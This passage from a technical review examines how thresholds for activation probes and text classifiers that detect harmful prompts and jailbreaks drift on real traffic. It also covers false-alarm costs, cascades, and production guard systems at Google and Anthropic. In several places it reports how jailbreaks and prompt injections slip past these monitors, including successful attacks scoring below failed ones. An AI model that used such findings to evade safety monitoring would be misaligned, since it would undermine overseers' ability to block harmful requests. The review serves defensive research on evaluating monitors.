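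The other mistake is to assume that a high AUROC means a high TPR at a strict false-positive budget. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with banks of benign and harmful examples, on a family of jailbreaks that add a suffix to the request. On Llama-2 the AUROC was 0.942. If the scores were normally distributed, that would predict a TPR of about 73% at the realised FPR of 5.4%, but the TPR was 11.4%. The missed attacks scored just below the threshold, and at an FPR of 7.6% the detector caught every attack. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure. They had already set the threshold on real users' prompts, so fixing it would have required a larger budget or a better score rather than a better calibration set.

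Some shifts worsen the ranking by moving harmful and benign scores in opposite directions. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful and 100 benign requests into jailbreak-style wrappers. Based on the effects they report, the average harmful score fell by about 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, the average benign score rose by about 0.03, and the AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Checking benign scores alone would have revealed little of this change.

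The choice of classifier can also determine how well the scores still rank harmful prompts above benign ones after the inputs change. Luo and colleagues' tree-based classifier, a logistic regression and a linear support-vector machine all had AUROCs near 0.98 on the original data. Across the same shifted sets, the average fell to 0.75 for the tree-based classifier, 0.64 for the support-vector machine and 0.55 for the logistic regression. An AUROC of 0.55 is close to chance, so a new threshold would help the logistic regression little. On a Japanese translation of the prompts, even the tree-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.23, so benign prompts mostly scored higher than harmful ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the translation, which made the prompts resemble one another, and do not count it as clean evidence.

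### When only the prevalence changes

A change in the prevalence of harmful inputs alone leaves the FPR and TPR unchanged, but it changes the share of alarms that are correct. In the running example at a 1% FPR, 98% of alarms are correct when half of all inputs are harmful, but only 34% are correct when 1% of inputs are harmful. The share can be far lower at the prevalence of real traffic, which is the main reason false positives are a problem.

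The two kinds of change are easy to confuse because both can raise the share of traffic that the probe flags. Suppose that one input in a thousand is harmful. The probe then flags 1.05% of all traffic. That figure rises to about 3.4% if benign scores rise by 0.5, or if benign scores stay the same and a wave of attacks raises the harmful share to 5%. The operator has to read a sample of the flagged inputs to know which has happened.

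Measures that mix the two groups have the same weakness. F1, for example, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful inputs caught. In the running example, the same probe and threshold give an F1 of 0.66 when half of the inputs are harmful and 0.40 when one in a hundred is. Luo and colleagues tested a probe on WildJailbreak, a public set of prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. At the old threshold, F1 fell from 0.925 on the original data to 0.559, and refitting the threshold with some labelled examples raised it to 0.664. Most of the gap between the old and refitted thresholds came from the mix of classes. When they weighted both datasets to equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, a threshold chosen on the original data gave an F1 of 0.790, against 0.796 for the best possible one. Two other internal scores, HiddenDetect and one based on a refusal direction,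 kept larger gaps under the same weighting, so prevalence does not fully explain the gaps.

Even for Luo and colleagues' own score, the good result held only for a threshold in the middle of the range. Two score distributions can match in the middle but differ in the tails. When the researchers set the threshold from a high quantile of benign scores, the standard procedure for a false-positive budget, it caught 3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, while the ideal threshold caught 25%.

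### Which way the rate drifts

Curated benign prompts, like those from Dolly, tend to score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on them usually gives an FPR above the budget on real traffic. One reason is that the curated prompts can come from the same source as the probe's benign training data, and training also lowers the scores of new prompts in the same style.

Prompt style also matters, apart from any training overlap. People who write instruction datasets mostly produce short, polite, complete requests on mild subjects. Real users paste in long documents, swear, ask for violent fiction and leave sentences unfinished. If such features are more common in the harmful training data than in the curated benign data, logistic regression can give them positive weight. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a filter that scores text by its improbability under a language model. The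 filter has no benign training examples, yet thresholds set on curated prompts still exceeded the false-positive budget on real traffic for all four models. This supports the style explanation and shows that training overlap cannot be the whole cause.

The false-positive rate can also fall when inputs change. Tehabsim and colleagues set HiddenDetect's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on curated prompts and ran it on Mistral-7B, where it flagged 2.6% of benign prompts in one set of real chat logs and 1.6% in another. It caught only 3.7% of attacks, averaged over twelve families. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts raised that to only 9.4%, because the detector ranked attacks above benign prompts poorly, with a mean AUROC of 0.626 on that model.

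Schwarz's results show that the data alone do not determine the direction of the drift. His simple linear probes, with their thresholds unchanged, flagged most of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs. He then trained three other kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on the same activations and examples, and set their thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests, as before. These flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests in the pairs and caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Both tests used the same requests, so the difference came from the fitted classifier, which determines what part of the shift affects the score.

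A rise in the FPR is easy to notice because users complain and the review queue grows. A fall produces fewer alarms, which an operator may well take for good news. Shire and Kim found one such case among 18, when they left a probe and its threshold unchanged through an update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next. The probe caught 36.5% of harmful prompts after the update, down from 73.8%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

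## Testing a fixed threshold on benign requests it was not set on

The direction of drift depends on the probe as well as on the traffic, so an operator has to measure it. To run the test, one freezes everything that affects the score (the layer, the tokens the probe reads, the standardisation constants and the weights) together with the threshold. One then runs the probe on benign requests from several sources and records the share of each that it flags. Four sources cover most of what researchers have tried:

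- Curated instructions, including held-out prompts from the calibration source. If the FPR is well above the budget even here, the threshold was wrong before any shift.
- Real users' prompts.
- Harmless prompts with alarming words.
- Legitimate requests on harmful topics, such as an analyst's questions about malware.

Each source of benign prompts needs its own false-positive rate, because a pooled rate depends mostly on the mix of sources. Tsatsos's probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 1% of ordinary instructions and 35% of benign prompts that sound dangerous, or 26% of all 1,819 benign prompts in his test. In traffic where one benign request in twenty sounds dangerous, the same probe would flag 2.7% of benign requests.

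The measured false-positive rate (FPR) is subject to sampling error from both the calibration set and the test set. With 500 test prompts, a measured FPR of 5% has a 95% interval of about 3% to 7%. A gap between the target and measured rates is evidence of drift only if it is larger than sampling error from both sets can explain. To learn whether a new threshold would close the gap, the operator also needs harmful requests, preferably ones that resemble the benign set.

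### The benign sets and their limits

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets and one that a researcher built for the purpose. The sizes below are the ones used in the studies discussed here.

| Set | Contents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Curated instructions; 200 prompts for calibration | Easier than real traffic, and often part of a probe's training data |
| Alpaca | Ordinary instructions; 500 prompts | Almost no sensitive content |
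| ToxicChat | Real users' chatbot prompts; about 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing | Users of one kind of service |
| WildChat | Real users' chatbot prompts; 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing | Automatic process assigned the benign labels |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts of ten types, with 200 harmful counterparts | Too small to confirm a rate below 1% |
| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 1,319 prompts that sound harmful | The benchmark's own moderation judged them safe |
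| Twin-70 | 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic | Language models wrote the requests, and one researcher labelled them |

Label errors limit how low an FPR a test can confirm. If 2% of the prompts in a set labeled benign are harmful, a perfect probe flags 2% of that set. To check a 1% FPR budget on such a set, someone would have to read the flagged prompts. This matters most for WildChat and OR-Bench, where no person checked every label.

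XSTest labels which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse, but the set is small. One flag among its 250 safe prompts is a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and zero flags would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of real-user data represents every deployment. A coding assistant or a medical service receives different requests than a general chatbot does, and an operator who has access to real traffic should use it.

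### Real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues at the University at Albany ran the most complete test of a threshold on real traffic. They used four open chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. For each model, they trained a logistic regression probe on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts and chose its layer by cross-validation. The benign prompts came from Dolly, Alpaca and OR-Bench, so they included both ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

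They set the threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 other Dolly prompts, then left it unchanged and counted false positives on ToxicChat and WildChat. They also measured the TPR on twelve families of published jailbreak prompts, averaged over the families. Finally, they set a new threshold on separate ToxicChat prompts and measured the TPR again. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
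|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The realised FPR was two to five times the budget in every case. If benign scores were normally distributed with the same spread in each dataset, these rates would mean that ToxicChat prompts score 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than Dolly prompts, and WildChat prompts 0.6 to 1.0 higher. Under the same assumptions, the ToxicChat shift would give an FPR of roughly 3% to 6% at a 1% budget.

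Sample size seems unlikely to explain the Dolly threshold's higher FPR, although that threshold came from 200 prompts and the ToxicChat threshold from about 1,000. All eight of the probe's rates exceed the 9% that chance could produce with 200 calibration prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also drew subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set, and thresholds from those subsets still gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold. They ran this check on MTK, their main detector, so for the linear probe the 9% bound is the only evidence against the sample-size explanation.

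Other detectors drifted in the same way. With thresholds set on Dolly, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of ToxicChat prompts, and GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts, flagged 8% to 30%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% budget. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks do not explain the excess. ToxicChat and WildChat both contain real users' prompts, and thresholds set on one held up better on the other than Dolly thresholds did, though they still did not transfer exactly.

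The new threshold brought the probe's realised FPR back down to between about 3% and 5% on held-out ToxicChat prompts. It also lowered the mean TPR by 25 points on Llama-2, from 95.4% to 70.5%, and by 36 points on Vicuna. The probe's weights and the attack prompts were unchanged, so the drop in TPR came from the change in threshold. At the old threshold, the 95.4% TPR had come with an FPR of 19.8% on ToxicChat, which was not apparent from the FPR on Dolly prompts.

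At a 1% budget, which Tehabsim and colleagues consider closer to what a deployed system needs, the probe caught fewer than half of the attacks on every model:

| Model | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at a 1% budget | Realised FPR on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 36.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 41.6% | 0.4% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 28.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 18.8% | 1.2% |

The AUROCs did not rank the models correctly. The Llama-2 probe had a higher AUROC than the Llama-3 probe but caught fewer attacks, with more false positives. The same was true of the Vicuna probe compared with the Mistral probe. No detector that used the model's internals had a TPR above 41.6% at this budget, although MTK's mean AUROC reached 0.962. The linear probe had the highest TPR of the four such detectors on three of the four models.

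The realised FPRs at the 1% target are rough estimates, because 1% of 500 test prompts is only five prompts. The six false positives on Llama-2 give a 95% interval for the FPR of about 0.4% to 2.6%.

Detection varied widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one family that the detector ranked well (an AUROC of 0.85 or more) but caught less than 20% of the time. Catching an attack prompt is also different from preventing harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that an automatic judge had labeled harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

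These failures occurred mainly because the Dolly threshold was in the wrong place. Attacks still ranked well above most real users' prompts, and a new threshold brought the FPR back within budget. The TPR was lower afterwards because real users' prompts lie closer to the attacks than Dolly prompts do. Changing the model can change the threshold needed with much less loss of ranking. When Shire and Kim kept the prompts fixed and replaced the model in 18 test cases, the largest rise in the FPR was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

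### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Tsatsos used OR-Bench and XSTest, which, unlike most real users' prompts, test whether a probe reacts to vocabulary. He trained his four probes on all 450 XSTest prompts, so they had already been trained on harmless uses of "kill" and "attack". He then scored three unseen sets: 500 Alpaca instructions, the 1,319 benign OR-Bench prompts, and 655 OR-Bench prompts labeled toxic. He used the default threshold of zero, which was not chosen to meet a false-positive budget.

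| Model | Alpaca prompts flagged | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged | Toxic OR-Bench prompts flagged | AUROC, toxic against benign OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3% | 29% | 67% | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 35% | 59% | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 42% | 70% | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 29% | 81% | 0.840 |

The low AUROCs suggest that the probes often fail to rank toxic prompts above benign ones, and a calculation supports this. At the default threshold, the balanced errors (the average of the two error rates) are 31%, 38%, 36% and 24%. If the scores for each class followed normal curves of equal spread, the lowest balanced errors that any threshold could reach at these AUROCs would be 32%, 38%, 35% and 24%. The default threshold was therefore already close to the best available, and moving it would only reduce one error rate by raising the other. Under the same approximation,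 a threshold that flagged 5% of the benign OR-Bench prompts would catch about 15% of the toxic ones on Llama-3.1-8B and 41% on Qwen2.5-32B.

An evaluation on ordinary instructions alone would have missed all of this. Tsatsos found that every probe separated the toxic OR-Bench prompts from the Alpaca instructions with an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998.

Probes trained on XSTest performed worse on OR-Bench. On XSTest, when Tsatsos held out each type of prompt together with its harmful counterpart, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text. On OR-Bench, the text classifier's AUROC fell to 0.640, and the probes' lead over it shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. These probes seem to partly detect the appearance of harm.

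A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts also transferred poorly, catching only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts because those scored lower. The probes had trained on the XSTest prompts, which probably widened the gap, because a logistic regression with thousands of weights places its training examples far from the boundary. Harmful prompts need to be held out when setting a threshold for a target detection rate, just as benign prompts do for a target false-positive rate.

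The same probes did worse after a change of model. Tsatsos applied them unchanged to DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training the same base models on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The probes flagged 38% to 68% of benign OR-Bench prompts. Both the inputs and the activations had shifted from those the probes were fitted to.

Schwarz obtained a very different result on harmless prompts with alarming words. His probes for five open models flagged between 0% and 1.2% of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. The two findings are compatible because Schwarz's probes learned to separate blunt harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and he set their thresholds on blunt harmful requests, which score far above XSTest's harmless prompts. He did not run the probes on XSTest's harmful prompts, which are hard to distinguish from their harmless counterparts. A low FPR on XSTest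 therefore shows that a probe does not flag a prompt for a single alarming word at that threshold, but not whether it can tell XSTest's harmful prompts from its harmless ones.

### Legitimate requests on harmful topics

Schwarz, an independent researcher, built matched pairs of requests to test whether a probe can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject. The two requests in a pair are also similar in form, but fulfilling the harmful one would materially enable harm. His primary set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs in ten categories.

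Each probe's weights were the difference between the average activations of the harmful and the harmless training requests. The probe used the highest value of each coordinate across a request's tokens. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95% of 100 other harmful requests scored above it, then applied each probe and its threshold unchanged to the pairs.

| Model | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Balanced error, frozen threshold | Balanced error, refitted threshold |
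|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 98.6% | 0% | 49% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% | 37% | 23% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. In four of the five models, the probe flagged all seven legitimate requests in at least one category. The near-perfect AUROCs on the broad test did not reveal this problem, and neither did an ordinary over-refusal test (see the XSTest column).

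The detection target is only part of the cause. In all five models, the threshold flagged at most three of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, so the usual threshold, set for a 5% FPR on XSTest, would have been no higher and would have flagged at least as many of the legitimate requests in the pairs. This is because those requests, which are on harmful topics, score far above XSTest's prompts. In every model, the middle 80% of their scores lies entirely above the middle 80% of XSTest's.

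The last two columns separate the threshold failure from the ranking failure. Refitting the threshold on other pairs cut the balanced error by 14 to 21 points, which is the part due to the threshold. The remaining error of 23% to 33% is due to the ranking failure. Schwarz had defined a serious failure in advance as a loss of more than 0.10 in AUROC, a balanced error above 20% after refitting, and a clear problem at the frozen threshold, each beyond statistical doubt. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mistral Small 24B met every condition. The evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed because the lower limits of their intervals fell short of the required margins.

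Three more sets of pairs, 380 pairs in all, gave similar results. The unchanged thresholds flagged 84% to 100% of the harmful requests and 47% to 100% of the legitimate ones.

Text classifiers fail in a similar way. Schwarz trained classifiers on the text of the same 200 requests, using counts of words or of short character sequences. Their AUROCs fell from 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test to 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, close to chance, and they flagged 66% and 80% of the legitimate requests. The activation probes lost less of their ability to rank requests. Much of the problem seems to come from the narrow training data, in which harmful and harmless requests differ in almost everything.

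Better fitting and broader data reduced the errors. Logistic regression on the same activations ranked the pairs better, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89, and with a refitted threshold its balanced error was below 20% for four of the five models. In a separate test on three models, Schwarz used a reference collection with 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and methods that give less weight to directions in which activations vary widely anyway. On the collection's validation split, the thresholds caught 565 of 595 harmful requests and flagged one of 479 harmless ones. On Twin-70, the same thresholds caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones.

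Those rates are far lower than 69% to 99%, but they are about 60 to 120 times the 0.2% measured on the validation data. On the other three sets, the thresholds flagged only 5% to 14% of the legitimate requests, but detection fell to between 56% and 91%. The reference data, the prompt format and the way the probe combined tokens all changed at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

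Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction most fully (see the previous section). Classifiers trained only on Twin-70 had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on two of the other sets, so they had learned more than features specific to those 70 pairs. But the pairs came from one researcher's process, so they may share patterns that natural requests lack.

No second person checked Schwarz's labels, but a language model that judged the requests without seeing the labels agreed with 94% of them, and removing the disputed pairs changed the FPR by less than four points. The same model agreed that the two requests had a similar form in only 72% of pairs, so wording may help to separate some of the others. Two of the five models were community versions with altered refusal behaviour, but the clear failures and the mixed cases each included both altered and unaltered models. The pairs were written to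 be hard, so the rates are a poor guide to how many false alarms ordinary traffic would produce. The rates do matter for services whose users are security researchers, moderators or clinicians.

### When the harmful requests change as well

A threshold can keep its false-positive rate and still miss more attacks when attackers change their methods. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on three released text classifiers that detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model processes. These classifiers are not activation probes, but their thresholds work the same way. For each classifier, Biswas set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on 399 benign prompts from one clean benchmark and applied it unchanged to five test conditions.

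With 399 benign prompts, about four scores lie above that threshold. The binomial rule for a 1% budget would accept only the highest score as the threshold, so the one used was not guaranteed to stay within the budget even on data of the same kind. Across the five conditions, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks had an average attack probability of at most 1%, far below a typical decision boundary.

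Near-zero scores on attacks do not by themselves mean a ranking failure, because the benign inputs may score even lower. The AUROC on the new data measures whether the ranking still holds. If the threshold lies well above the attack scores, a small adjustment will not be enough to catch the attacks. An operator also cannot rely on an overall measure of probability calibration. One classifier had a calibration error of 0.06 on attacks and benign inputs together but 0.91 on the attacks alone, because the many benign inputs diluted the errors.

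Default thresholds are no more reliable. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared released detectors with an activation-based classifier on malicious and benign prompts from many sources. ProtectAI's text classifier had an FPR of 4.2% but missed every plainly harmful request. Another, from deepset, caught 99.8% of the attacks but flagged 82.4% of the benign prompts. Both were trained on prompt injections, so plainly harmful requests were outside ProtectAI's original task. Judging either classifier requires both its FPR and its detection rate.

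Luo and colleagues found that their attention-based score caught failed jailbreaks more often than successful ones. They set a threshold on benign prompts for a 5% false-positive rate, and the realised rate was 5.7%, close to the target. They then tested 100 harmful requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, of which 27 drew a harmful reply, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. At the 5% threshold, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed requests but only four of the 27 successful ones. At a 10% target rate (11.1% realised), it blocked 59 of the failed requests and eight of the successful ones.

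Most of the filter's allowed false positives were requests that the model would have declined or answered harmlessly. The number of harmful replies fell from 27 to 23, but their share among the requests let through rose from 27% to 35%. The score had an AUROC of 0.22 for predicting which attacks succeed, so successful attacks usually scored below failed ones. With only 27 successes, the interval is wide (0.11 to 0.34), but it excludes chance. The reversal appeared on three models and with two judges.

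Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because every threshold catches a larger share of the failed attacks than of the successful ones. The score still separated harmful from benign requests in the wrappers, with an AUROC of 0.80, so the ranking would look adequate in an evaluation that labels requests only by intent, but it fails for the outcome the operator wants to prevent, a successful attack. The same features did contain information about success. A classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on them to predict success directly had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out requests, 0.88 when the kind of wrapper was also new to the classifier, and 0.73 on the separate WildJailbreak prompts.

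## What false positives cost in benign traffic

At a given false-positive rate, the number of false alarms is proportional to the amount of benign traffic. Suppose the probe in the running example scores one million requests a day, 1,000 harmful and 999,000 benign. With the threshold at 2.33, the FPR is 1% and the TPR is 50%. The probe then flags 500 harmful requests and 9,990 benign ones a day, so about 5% of the requests it flags are harmful.

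### The base-rate formula

If π is the prevalence, then

share of alarms that are correct = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

When harm is rare, π is close to 0, so the FPR affects the share of correct alarms far more than the TPR does. In this example, raising the TPR from 50% to 100% would increase that share only to 9%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% with the TPR still at 50% would increase it to 33%.

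Drift has a large effect for the same reason. A one-standard-deviation rise in scores on benign inputs brings the FPR to 9.2%, and the probe then raises about 92,000 false alarms a day. About 0.5% of alarms are correct at that rate, or 0.9% if scores on harmful inputs rise as well.

The argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' theorem to intrusion alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At an FPR of one in 1,000, about 2% would be correct. Axelsson believed that the security officer would then soon learn to ignore the alarms, though he did not measure how officers behave.

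A very strict threshold can make most alarms correct, but the probe then catches few harmful requests. In the running example, a threshold of 3.81 makes half of the alarms correct, but the probe catches about 69 of the 1,000 harmful requests.

### The price of one more catch

If each false alarm costs *c*, the cost per extra harmful request caught by lowering the threshold is

*c* · ((1 − π)/π) · (increase in FPR)/(increase in TPR)

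In the running example, with a million requests a day, this gives:

| FPR | False alarms a day | Harmful requests caught | Alarms that are correct | False alarms per extra catch, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 220 | 18% | 4.5 (compared with no probe) |
| 1% | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% | 32 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 750 | 1.5% | 160 |
| 10% | 99,900 | 850 | 0.8% | 500 |

At a 1% FPR, the probe raises an average of 20 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, but lowering the threshold to catch one more adds about 66. This is because there are 999 benign requests for each harmful one, and the density of harmful scores at that threshold is 15 times the density of benign scores. Lowering the threshold further is worthwhile only if one more catch is worth more to the operator than avoiding 66 false alarms.

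Drift also raises the average number of false alarms per harmful request caught. If only the benign scores rise by one standard deviation, that number goes from 20 to 184. Resetting the threshold to a 1% FPR brings the daily total back to 9,990 false alarms, but the probe then catches only 160 harmful requests, or one for every 62 false alarms. If the harmful scores rose by the same amount as the benign ones, the reset brings the number back to 20.

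### What the operator does with an alarm

The cost *c* varies widely with the operator's response. The table compares four responses before and after the one-standard-deviation rise in benign scores, assuming that a human reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm.

| Response | What a false alarm costs | Daily load at a 1% FPR | Daily load after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the request | A user loses a legitimate answer | 9,990 benign requests refused | About 92,000 |
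| Send it to a stronger classifier | One more model call, and some delay | 10,490 calls | About 92,000 |
| Send it to a human reviewer | Reviewer time, and some loss of privacy | 350 hours | About 3,100 hours |
| Log it only | Storage, and time if someone searches the log | 10,490 records | About 92,000 |

If alarms trigger blocking, users bear the whole burden of false positives, and a single one can end a long agent task. Human review takes time even when the alarm is correct. At a 1% FPR, reviewers would spend about 42 minutes for every harmful request they find, rising to about six hours after the shift. Logging is the least burdensome response, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on the log.

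*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that when hackers are a small share of users, acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, which fall between these extremes.

An operator can use a looser threshold if the probe's alarms go to a stronger classifier, an arrangement known as a cascade. Suppose the probe runs at a 10% FPR and the second classifier flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the benign ones. The system then refuses 765 harmful requests and 999 benign ones, so 43% of its refusals are correct. The cascade takes about 100,000 extra model calls a day.

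The 1% may be too low, because the second classifier receives only benign requests that the probe scored high, which are probably harder than average. If it flags 5% of them, only 13% of refusals are correct. A cascade also cannot recover a harmful request that the probe scores too low to pass on. If benign scores drift upwards, the operator may notice a larger computing bill before an increase in complaints.

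### Pricing errors in the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, rather than starting from a false-positive budget. The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary benign prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging "hard negatives", which are legitimate security requests that resemble attacks. According to their list of data splits, the validation data held only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the hard negatives counted in the final evaluation but did not affect the choice of threshold.

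These weights apply to error rates, so the costs they imply for individual errors depend on π, the prevalence of attacks. Per request, the expected cost of false alarms is *c* · (1 − π) · FPR, where *c* is the cost of one false alarm, and the expected cost of misses is the cost of one miss times π times the miss rate. Weighting the FPR 10 times as heavily as the miss rate therefore treats one missed attack as equivalent to (1 − π)/(10π) false alarms. That is about 100 false alarms if one request in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 is.

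Kramár and colleagues had first given misses a weight of 1, and they raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. The results for the design they selected show what the change cost:

| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
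| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |

In traffic of a million requests a day, including 1,000 short attacks, the new weights would catch about 81 more attacks and flag about 4,900 more ordinary requests, or about 60 extra false alarms per extra attack caught. That ratio would be higher in traffic with many hard negatives or long prompts.

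This kind of tuning works poorly on long inputs. The researchers set thresholds on short prompts and tested the probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, which they made by surrounding a coding question or an attack with whole code repositories.

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
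| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Nonlinear, sum of the highest values from 20 detectors | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The first three probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long ones, averaging dilutes the attacks, so the first probe misses nearly all of them, and its low FPR does not reflect this. The next two use the highest value in the text, so each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The selected probe also takes a maximum, but over windows of ten tokens, and weights the tokens within each window by learned attention scores. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but raised the training cost 22-fold.

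In Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, judges requests whose probe scores fall between the thresholds. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and overlap. The share of requests sent to Flash is 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. The lower figure fits the cost better, since one-fiftieth would correspond to 2% of requests if all were equally long. Flash does not review requests that score above the upper threshold, so it cannot correct false positives there.

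### Refusals in Anthropic's production traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure from live traffic for a system that guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike most work on harm probes, the paper appeared in the proceedings of a major conference, ICLR.

A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude writes its answer. When the score passes a threshold, a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. One alarm during an answer blocks everything after it, so a brief spike in the score could cut off a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and used a loss function that heavily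 penalises confident alarms on harmless text.

The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scores live requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, it would have refused 110 times as many. The table compares this system with three others that Anthropic tested:

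| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.073% |
| One text classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system used by far the least compute and was the hardest to break. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The system did not have the lowest refusal rate, but the rates are only roughly comparable because the systems did not all guard the same model.

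Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from a 2025 figure of 0.38% for the original classifiers. But Anthropic's earlier post, *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives 0.38% as the increase in refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design.

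The first two systems in the table show that drift can also lower the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. If Anthropic deployed the thresholds unchanged, WildChat was a conservative calibration set for this service, whereas Dolly prompts had produced thresholds that were too low for real users.

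Anthropic's announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, and they do not report how many of those refusals were mistakes. Because nearly all traffic is benign, 0.05% is effectively an upper limit on the FPR, but the share of refusals that were correct could be almost anything. On a million queries a day, the system would refuse 500. If 1,000 of the queries were harmful, all 500 refusals could be correct, but if only ten were harmful, at least 490 would be wrong.

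### Who receives the false alarms

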